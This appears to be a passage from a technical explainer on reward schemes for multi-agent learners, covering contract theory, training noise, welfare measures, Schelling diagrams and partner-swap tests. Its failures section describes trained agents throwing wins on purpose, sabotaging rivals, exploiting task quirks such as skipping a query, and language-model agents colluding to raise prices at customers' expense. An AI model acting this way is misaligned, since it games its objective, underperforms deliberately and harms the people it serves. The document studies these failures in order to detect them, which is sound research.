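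Ray and Weretka's warning about joint rewards carries over more directly to trained agents, because the argument doesn't involve wages or refusals. Under natural assumptions about luck, competitive contracts lead to a single stable outcome when workers feel ill will toward each other. Joint rewards for workers with goodwill can lead to several, which may include the trap described earlier in which everyone idles. They suggest using less team reward than would otherwise be best, so that each worker does better by working even when the others idle.

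A designer who writes goodwill into the objective should also notice what it refers to. In Ray and Weretka's model, each worker cares about the others' utility, which already includes their concern for everyone else. If w is the weight on each colleague's utility in a group of n, the effective weight on that colleague's own payoff, relative to one's own, is

w / (1 − (n − 2)w)

With 20 agents and w = 0.04, this is 0.14. With w = −0.04 it is only about −0.023, because ill will towards someone who also feels ill will partly cancels out. Above w = 1/19 (about 0.053), the utilities no longer settle on finite values. Adding the other agents' payoffs to each agent's objective, instead of adding their objectives, avoids this problem.

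### Luck as noise in the update

A learner that doesn't mind risk still suffers from luck, because luck makes the training signal noisy. If luck is the main source of noise, the number of runs needed for a given accuracy is roughly proportional to

(variance of the objective) / (effect of the agent's own effort)²

For agents that don't care about each other's payoffs, minimising this ratio gives u = −ρv, the same rule that protects risk-averse workers. When ρ = 0.5, training with an individual reward takes a third more runs than with the best relative reward, and training with a pure team reward takes four times as many as with the best relative reward. Subtracting the other agent's full result does no better than an individual reward.

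When agents compare rewards, their envy and guilt add to both the noise and the incentive. The next table computes the same ratio for the agents' whole objective and compares the result with Bartling's formula. It shows u divided by v because the overall scale of rewards has no effect in training methods that normalise them.

| Concern (ρ = 0.5) | Best u/v for hired workers | Least noisy u/v for trained agents |
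|---|---|---|
| None | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Status seeking (α = 0.3, β = −0.15) | −0.53 | −0.35 |
| Inequity averse (α = 0.3, β = 0.15) | −0.18 | −0.42 |
| Equal envy and guilt (α = β = 0.3) | 0.15 | −0.45 |
| Extreme (α = β = 3) | 1.00 | 0.65 |

Moderate inequity aversion moved Bartling's workers towards a team reward, but it barely matters for trained agents. Inequity aversion has a large effect on them only when it is extreme, because the envy and guilt terms then fluctuate so much that they obscure the rest of the signal.

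For status seekers, the adjustment goes in the opposite direction. They already subtract part of the other's reward themselves, so the designer should subtract less. At α = 1 and β = −1, the least noisy u is zero, as in DeMarzo and Kaniel's contract. The contract's way of cancelling comparisons therefore remains useful in training, where noise takes the place of risk. DeMarzo and Kaniel's rat race does not arise in the same form, because it depends on employers having to raise real wages to keep workers.

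Noise also affects the choice among Itoh's schemes, where luck is independent. The table shows how many runs each scheme would need in the earlier worked example, where a working agent succeeds 40 per cent of the time. The figures are relative to an individual reward for agents with no concern for each other's payoffs, which is set to 1.

| Scheme | No concern | Status seeking (α = 0.3, β = −0.15) | Inequity averse (α = 0.3, β = 0.15) |
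|---|---|---|---|
| Individual (pays for own success) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Relative (pays for succeeding alone) | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Pure team (pays only if both succeed) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

For agents with separate tasks and independent luck, the individual reward gives by far the clearest signal, whatever their concern for each other's payoffs. Status seekers need smaller rewards under a relative scheme, but this doesn't help a designer who can scale rewards freely, and the scheme requires extra runs. The earlier advice to match the scheme to the agents' concern is therefore strongest when the range of rewards is fixed and weak when it isn't.

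These calculations probably exaggerate the drawbacks of sharing, because they leave out the randomness of an agent's own exploration, which affects every scheme. The COSAC experiments, in which shared credit did little harm, also suggest that the drawbacks are smaller than calculated.

Group-relative methods also reduce the correlation to use, because they already remove any luck common to all the attempts at a task. If every attempt takes place in the same frosty week, these methods remove the effect of the frost even under an individual reward. A relative reward helps only with luck that the agents share within an attempt but that varies between attempts, such as an outside service that is sometimes slow for both.

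### When agents can refuse

The participation constraint applies again when an agent can skip a task or choose between tasks. Suppose declining is worth 0 and two agents with α = β = 0.3 would each make an effort of 1, with a disutility of 0.5.

| Scheme | Average reward | Expected loss from inequality | Objective after effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own result minus the other's (v = 1, u = −1) | 0 | 0.48 | −0.98 |
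| Individual (v = 1, u = 0) | 1 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Pure team (v = u = 1) | 2 | 0 | 1.50 |

An agent trained under the first scheme would learn to decline tasks. A fixed reward of 1 for accepting would keep it working, and because that reward is only a number, Bartling's case for team pay still wouldn't fully apply. But the fixed reward would also encourage the agent to accept tasks that it should leave to others.

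The constraint matters most when rewards are real payments, or when they have a ceiling that leaves no room to add a fixed amount. Both can happen when agents belong to different owners. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024) argue that methods which rewrite agents' rewards usually assume control over every agent's training and don't account for the cost of the intervention. In their framework, a principal learns to offer payments that depend on outcomes, and an agent learns to respond to them. They also describe related work in which one agent proposes how to redistribute rewards and the others can accept or veto the proposal.

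One of their examples shows what an agent can earn when payments can't be negative. The principal gains about 1.56 from a good outcome. Working costs the agent 0.8 and raises the chance of that outcome from 10 to 90 per cent. In the final step, a payment of 1 for the good outcome is just enough to make the agent work, since its expected gain from working, 0.9 − 0.8, equals the 0.1 it would expect without effort. The agent keeps an average of 0.1 after its costs, so it has no reason to refuse the contract. If the principal could also charge 0.1 for taking part, it could take that surplus, and the participation constraint would bind.

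Ivanov and colleagues then tested a principal with two agents in a version of Coins where a coin of an agent's own colour is worth five times as much to it as a coin of the other colour. The principal tried to raise the agents' total while paying them as little as possible. A simpler hand-written scheme with the same budget achieved a significantly lower total.

When payments are costly and the agents' alternatives vary between tasks, a designer may have to compute a separate scheme for each case. Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026), in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, train one neural network to do this for a whole class of problems, including contracts for several agents. A second network, trained beforehand, predicts how the agents will behave under a proposed scheme, and the first learns from that prediction. When a game has many stable outcomes, the method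 selects the most random one, but real agents might settle on another.

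## Testing a reward scheme on the trained agents

The contract formulas predict what agents would do if each played its best response to the scheme. Training can stop short of that, or produce behavior the designer didn't foresee. A designer can check the result in four steps: score the agents on their payoffs, test whether they face a social dilemma, pair them with unfamiliar partners, and change a feature of the task that they may be exploiting.

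### Scoring payoffs

Agents' objectives are a poor measure of a reward scheme, because agents can raise them while lowering the group's total payoff. When A has 10 apples and B has 6, with α = 1 and β = 0.25, their objectives add up to 9 + 2 = 11. If A throws away four apples, that sum rises to 12, but the pair's total falls from 16 apples to 12.

Shared rewards can mislead in the same way. Radke and colleagues measured equality in Cleanup after teammates had split their rewards, so the single team of six scored a perfect 1 by definition, even though four agents mostly cleaned and two mostly picked apples. If the cleaners had picked none and the two pickers had picked equal amounts, equality measured on the payoffs before the split would have been one third.

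The usual equality index is 1 minus the Gini coefficient. For payoffs x₁ to xₙ it is

1 − Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n · Σ xᵢ)

where the upper sum counts every pair of agents twice. Nash welfare is the product of the payoffs, and taking its nth root puts it on the scale of a single payoff. The table compares two groups of five.

| Payoffs | Total | Equality | Nash welfare (nth root) | Worst-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
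| 100, 100, 100, 100, 0 | 400 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 70, 70, 70, 70, 70 | 350 | 1 | 70 | 70 |

The first group has the higher total, but the second does better on every other measure. The first group's equality of 0.8 is less impressive than it sounds, given that one agent gets nothing, because with five agents the index can't fall below 0.2 unless some payoffs are negative. The index also ignores the level of the payoffs, so five agents with one apple each score a perfect 1. Nash welfare responds to both level and balance, but a single zero payoff makes it zero. Mohamed and colleagues soften this by adding 1 to each payoff before multiplying and subtracting 1 at the end, which would give the first group about 39. Their most productive Clean Up agents had an average payoff of about 300 but scored only 70 on this measure. Choosing settings by total and by Nash welfare led to different learners,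 so a designer should pick the measure before seeing the results.

Fines can make payoffs negative, and the equality index then no longer makes sense. For two agents with payoffs of 6 and −4, the index is −1.5. In games with fines, the total payoff and the worst-off agent's payoff are safer measures.

Equality also depends on whether the designer averages each agent's earnings over episodes before calculating it. Two agents that take turns earning 100 and 0 have an equality of 0.5 in every episode and 1 over many episodes. Only the long-run figure distinguishes taking turns from the same agent always earning 100.

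Du and colleagues found little consensus on how to measure cooperation. Most studies add a count that suits the task, such as the amount of waste cleaned. These counts help explain a score but can't replace it. For example, Guo and colleagues measure restraint in Harvest by the number of apples left on the map, so agents that never pick any do very well on this measure.

### Reading a Schelling diagram

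A low total payoff may mean that the agents face a social dilemma, or only that they are unskilled. A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, helps distinguish these cases. It plots an agent's payoff against the number of other agents that cooperate, with one line for when that agent cooperates and one for when it defects.

Drawing a Schelling diagram requires two sets of policies, one for cooperators and one for defectors. Guo and colleagues took their cooperators from agents trained on a common reward and their defectors from agents trained on individual rewards, then averaged payoffs over 30 episodes. Hughes and colleagues instead forced the behaviour by changing the game. In Cleanup, they removed some agents' ability to clean, and in Harvest, they stopped some agents from picking apples where they were sparse.

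The payoffs below are invented. In the cleaning game, apples grow only if at least three of the five agents clean.

| Other agents cooperating | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning game, cooperate | 0 | 0 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Cleaning game, defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 60 |
| Harvesting game, cooperate | 5 | 10 | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| Harvesting game, defect | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 40 |

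If everyone cooperates, each agent gets the last number in the "cooperate" row, and if everyone defects, each gets the first number in the "defect" row. In both games, each agent gets more when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects (40 against 0 in one game, and 50 against 15 in the other).

The next step is to compare the two lines. In the cleaning game, defecting earns a higher reward than cooperating on the right, where many others cooperate. This incentive to defect is called greed. In the harvesting game, defecting earns more on the left, where few others cooperate, and the incentive is called fear.

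The lines also show where agents are likely to settle. When two others clean, a third agent gains 20 by joining them. When three others clean, a fourth would get 30 by joining and 50 by staying away. So three agents clean, two benefit without cleaning, and the total is 160 instead of the 200 they would get if all five cleaned. In the harvesting game, agents settle on either full cooperation or none. A group that already cooperates will keep cooperating, but a selfish group has no reason to start.

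Redrawing the lines with rewards instead of payoffs shows whether a scheme solves the problem. If each agent in the cleaning game keeps a share s of its own payoff and divides the rest among the others, a lone defector among four cleaners receives 60s + 30(1 − s), because the others are each left with a payoff of 30. When s is below one third, this is less than the 40 it would receive by cleaning too. But no value of s gives an agent a reason to be the first or second cleaner, so the group could still get stuck with nobody cleaning.

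A diagram depends on the chosen policies as well as the game. In Commons Harvest, Guo and colleagues found that agents earned more reward by cooperating when everyone else cooperated, whereas *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* found that they always earned more by defecting. The two studies used different versions of the game and trained the cooperators differently. In the second study's version of Clean Up, most of the "defectors" also cleaned the river, but later than the cooperators did. A designer who changes the scheme should therefore redraw the diagram with the new agents.

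The results also depend on the map. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, a lone defector could ruin the harvest on an open map, but not when the apples were in two separate rooms, because after emptying one room it still had to find its way into the other.

### Swapping in unfamiliar partners

Agents that train together may do well only because they have adapted to each other. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, test for this by training a separate set of background agents. The agents under test know the map but have never met these partners, and they don't learn during the test. There are three kinds of group:

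- In resident mode, the tested agents are the majority, which shows whether their cooperation survives a few strangers.
- In visitor mode, they are the minority and have to fit in with other agents' habits.
- In universalization mode, every player is a copy of one tested agent.

The paper's example is a maker of self-driving cars that doesn't know whether its cars will be rare on the road or common.

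The main score is the average payoff of the tested agents alone. Since they could raise it by exploiting their partners, the designer should also check whether the background agents do worse than they did without the tested agents. The total payoff of all players is less useful here because, as *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) points out, it is always zero in zero-sum games.

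Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained on the collective reward often coped worse with strangers than agents trained on individual rewards. Piche and colleagues trained language models on a team reward, and these models had the same weakness against greedy partners.

To test a reward scheme, a designer needs at least three sets of background agents: selfish ones, status seekers, and strangers trained under the same scheme as the tested agents. The last set is a control. If the tested agents do as badly with those strangers as with selfish agents, the cause is probably their partners' unfamiliar habits rather than exploitation.

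Universalization shows when agents have learned fixed roles. Five copies of an agent that only cleans pick no apples, and five copies of one that only eats soon run out of apples. Fixed roles are a fault only if the agents need to be interchangeable. Agents that share one neural network may avoid them, because the network has to learn every role. *Avalon-M1* cites hide-and-seek agents that shared a network and a team reward and still divided the labour.

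A designer can also have agents trained under different schemes compete against each other. *Offsetting Unequal Competition through RL-assisted Incentive Schemes* (2022) used teams of one weak and one strong player, and measured how much the weak player contributed to its team's score. With fixed incentives, rewarding individual agents trained the weak player better than rewarding the team.

### Changing a feature of the task

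Agents that pass the partner test may still depend on a quirk of the task, like the optimised prompts that chose by visible value and skipped the query. To find such quirks, the designer changes one feature of the task, keeps the dilemma the same, and tests the agents again without further training. Features worth changing include the starting positions, the order of the agents, the map layout, the group size and, for agents that play repeated rounds, the announcement of which round is the last.

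A lower score doesn't prove that the agents were exploiting the old feature, because the new version may be harder. A new group trained on the new version gives a fair comparison. If the new group does well where the old group fails, the old group had learned something too narrow.

Switching parts of the method on and off can then identify the cause of a failure. Mohamed and colleagues used this approach to trace the failure of their inequity-averse agents under a restricted view to the look-ahead. Removing the look-ahead partly restored cooperation, and adding it to agents that knew the true rewards destroyed their cooperation too.

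### Failures and their signs

The table lists six common failures. Several look alike in the total, so the signs concern who does what to whom.

| Failure | Visible sign | Change to the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Free riding | The total barely falls when an idle dummy replaces the agent | Share more reward, or deduct effort penalties from the team's total |
| Envious agents destroying others' payoffs | Agents pay to harm whoever is ahead, even without a prize for rank | Lower the envy weight, or share rewards with fines included |
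| Guilty agents throwing wins | An agent slows down once it is ahead and loses to weaker opponents | Lower the guilt weight, shorten the running sum, or use a team reward |
| Sabotage | Agents harm close rivals, and stop when the prize for rank goes | Replace rank with a fixed standard or an individual reward |
| Agreed draws | Close results with little effort, and much more effort against strangers | Use a fixed standard, or change opponents after every match |
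| One agent left with all the unpaid work | A high total with the same agent near zero in every episode | Use difference rewards, or rotate the roles |

An idle agent may be free riding, or it may never have learned that its work matters. The designer can find out by scripting the agent to work and watching its reward. If the reward falls, the agent gains by idling, and the agents should share more. If the reward rises, the agent hasn't learned that working benefits it, and a clearer signal (a larger retained share or a difference reward) is the better remedy. Guo and colleagues' results show why one setting won't suit every game. In Clean Up, the group's return was about 1,780 when agents valued another's reward half as much as their own and about 970 when they valued it equally, although the results varied widely between runs. In Gift Refinement, where tokens become more valuable when agents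 give them to each other, the return was 342 when agents valued others' rewards at three quarters of their own and 505 when they valued them equally.

Heavy use of the fining beam can be a sign of either envy or sabotage. McKee and colleagues found that selfish agents quickly learned not to punish each other, so fining that continues late in training under individual rewards suggests envy. In Harvest, the damage is visible when apples eaten rise much more than total return, as they did with Hughes and colleagues' envious agents.

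The Fehr–Schmidt formula shows when a guilty agent would give up a win on purpose. If a draw splits a prize of S equally, a win is worth S(1 − β) and a draw S/2, so the agent prefers a draw once β exceeds one half. If there are no draws, it prefers to lose once β exceeds 1 + α, as it does in both sets of weights given earlier for the language model OLMo 2. To check whether an agent is guilty or merely weak, the designer can hide the score. A guilty agent should start winning once it no longer knows it is ahead.

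Agreed draws are hard to spot because they look like cooperation. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) had language-model agents play a Cournot game, in which each firm chooses how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. When the prompts covered several rounds and the context was not zero-sum, the agents tended to cooperate instead of settling at the competitive equilibrium. Cooperating here means producing less to keep the price up at the customers' expense, though the same tendency would be welcome in Cleanup.

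Unpaid work can fall on one agent under individual rewards too. In one of Radke and colleagues' groups of six, five agents relied on a single cleaner, and few apples grew. Under a team reward, however, the total payoff is usually high, so an unequal division of work may need fixing only when the unequal payoffs affect people. In that case, rotating the roles by rule is more reliable than hoping the agents learn to take turns.

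### A factorial test of schemes and concerns

None of these tests shows whether the scheme suits the way the agents care about each other's payoffs. To find out, a designer can train every type of agent under every scheme. Three types (selfish, inequity averse and status seeking) and three schemes (individual, pure team and rank) make nine combinations.

Two small games are enough to tell the predictions apart. In the first, the pair of orchards, each agent can pick apples or spoil the other's, with the same effort penalties as before. The payoff is in points because luck, which has a standard deviation of 11.3, can make it negative. The team reward is the pair's total, and the prize gap is 40. With these settings, selfish agents pick 10 apples under every scheme, so any other number comes from the agents' concern about each other's payoffs. The second game is the prisoner's dilemma with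 payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and −1, and agents that draw split the prize. The table gives the outcome theory predicts for each agent when agents compare rewards.

| Type of agent | Individual reward | Pure team reward | Rank reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish (α = 0, β = 0) | Picks 10, spoils 0. Defects. | Picks 10, spoils 0. Cooperates. | Picks 10, spoils 5. Defects. |
| Inequity averse (α = 0.5, β = 0.4) | Picks 10.5, spoils 0.25. Both cooperate or both defect. | Picks 10, spoils 0. Cooperates. | Picks 11, spoils 5.5. Defects. |
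| Status seeking (α = 0.5, β = −0.4) | Picks 14.5, spoils 2.25. Defects. | Picks 10, spoils 0. Cooperates. | Picks 19, spoils 9.5. Defects. |

Since 10 apples is the efficient amount, more picking isn't better, and the designer should report the effort alongside the payoffs.

The team column gives the sharpest prediction, because its values should be the same for all three types. If they differ, the agents are probably comparing payoffs. In that case, inequity-averse agents would pick 10.5 apples under the team reward, and status seekers would pick 14.5. Status seekers would also defect in the dilemma, because defecting against a cooperator would be worth 4 + 0.4 × 6 = 6.4 to them, compared with 6 for mutual cooperation.

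The contest deliberately includes a lot of luck. With half as much luck and half the prize gap, status seekers would spend more effort on picking and spoiling than they could expect to gain, and the contest would have no stable outcome.

The design also needs two controls. One is a rank reward with equal prizes, which should produce no effort, as *Terminal Ranking Games* (2019) finds in its own model of a contest. The other is a set of agents whose own reward is rescaled without any information about the others, because adding concern to an objective also changes the overall scale of the numbers an agent learns from. Mohamed and colleagues included this second control, and in Commons Harvest it had the highest Nash welfare, so a gain over plain selfish agents doesn't by itself show that concern helped. They also tuned their settings on runs separate from the eight they reported. Eight runs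 per cell would mean training 72 pairs for each game, which is feasible in games this small.

Searches of the preprint literature found no study that tested all nine cells on trained agents. Wei and colleagues came closest by testing three: selfish agents under an individual reward, selfish agents under an averaged team reward, and inequity-averse agents under an individual reward. They did not test a rank reward or status seekers.

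Work on language models has varied the incentives but not the agents' envy and guilt. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) ran prisoner's dilemma tournaments with repeated play, competition between groups, or both. *The Energy Society* (2026), which compares a competitive and a cooperative setting, cites evidence from Tonini and Galke that competition between groups helps maintain cooperation. A fourth column in the design, where agents share rewards within a team and the teams compete for rank, would therefore be worth the extra runs.
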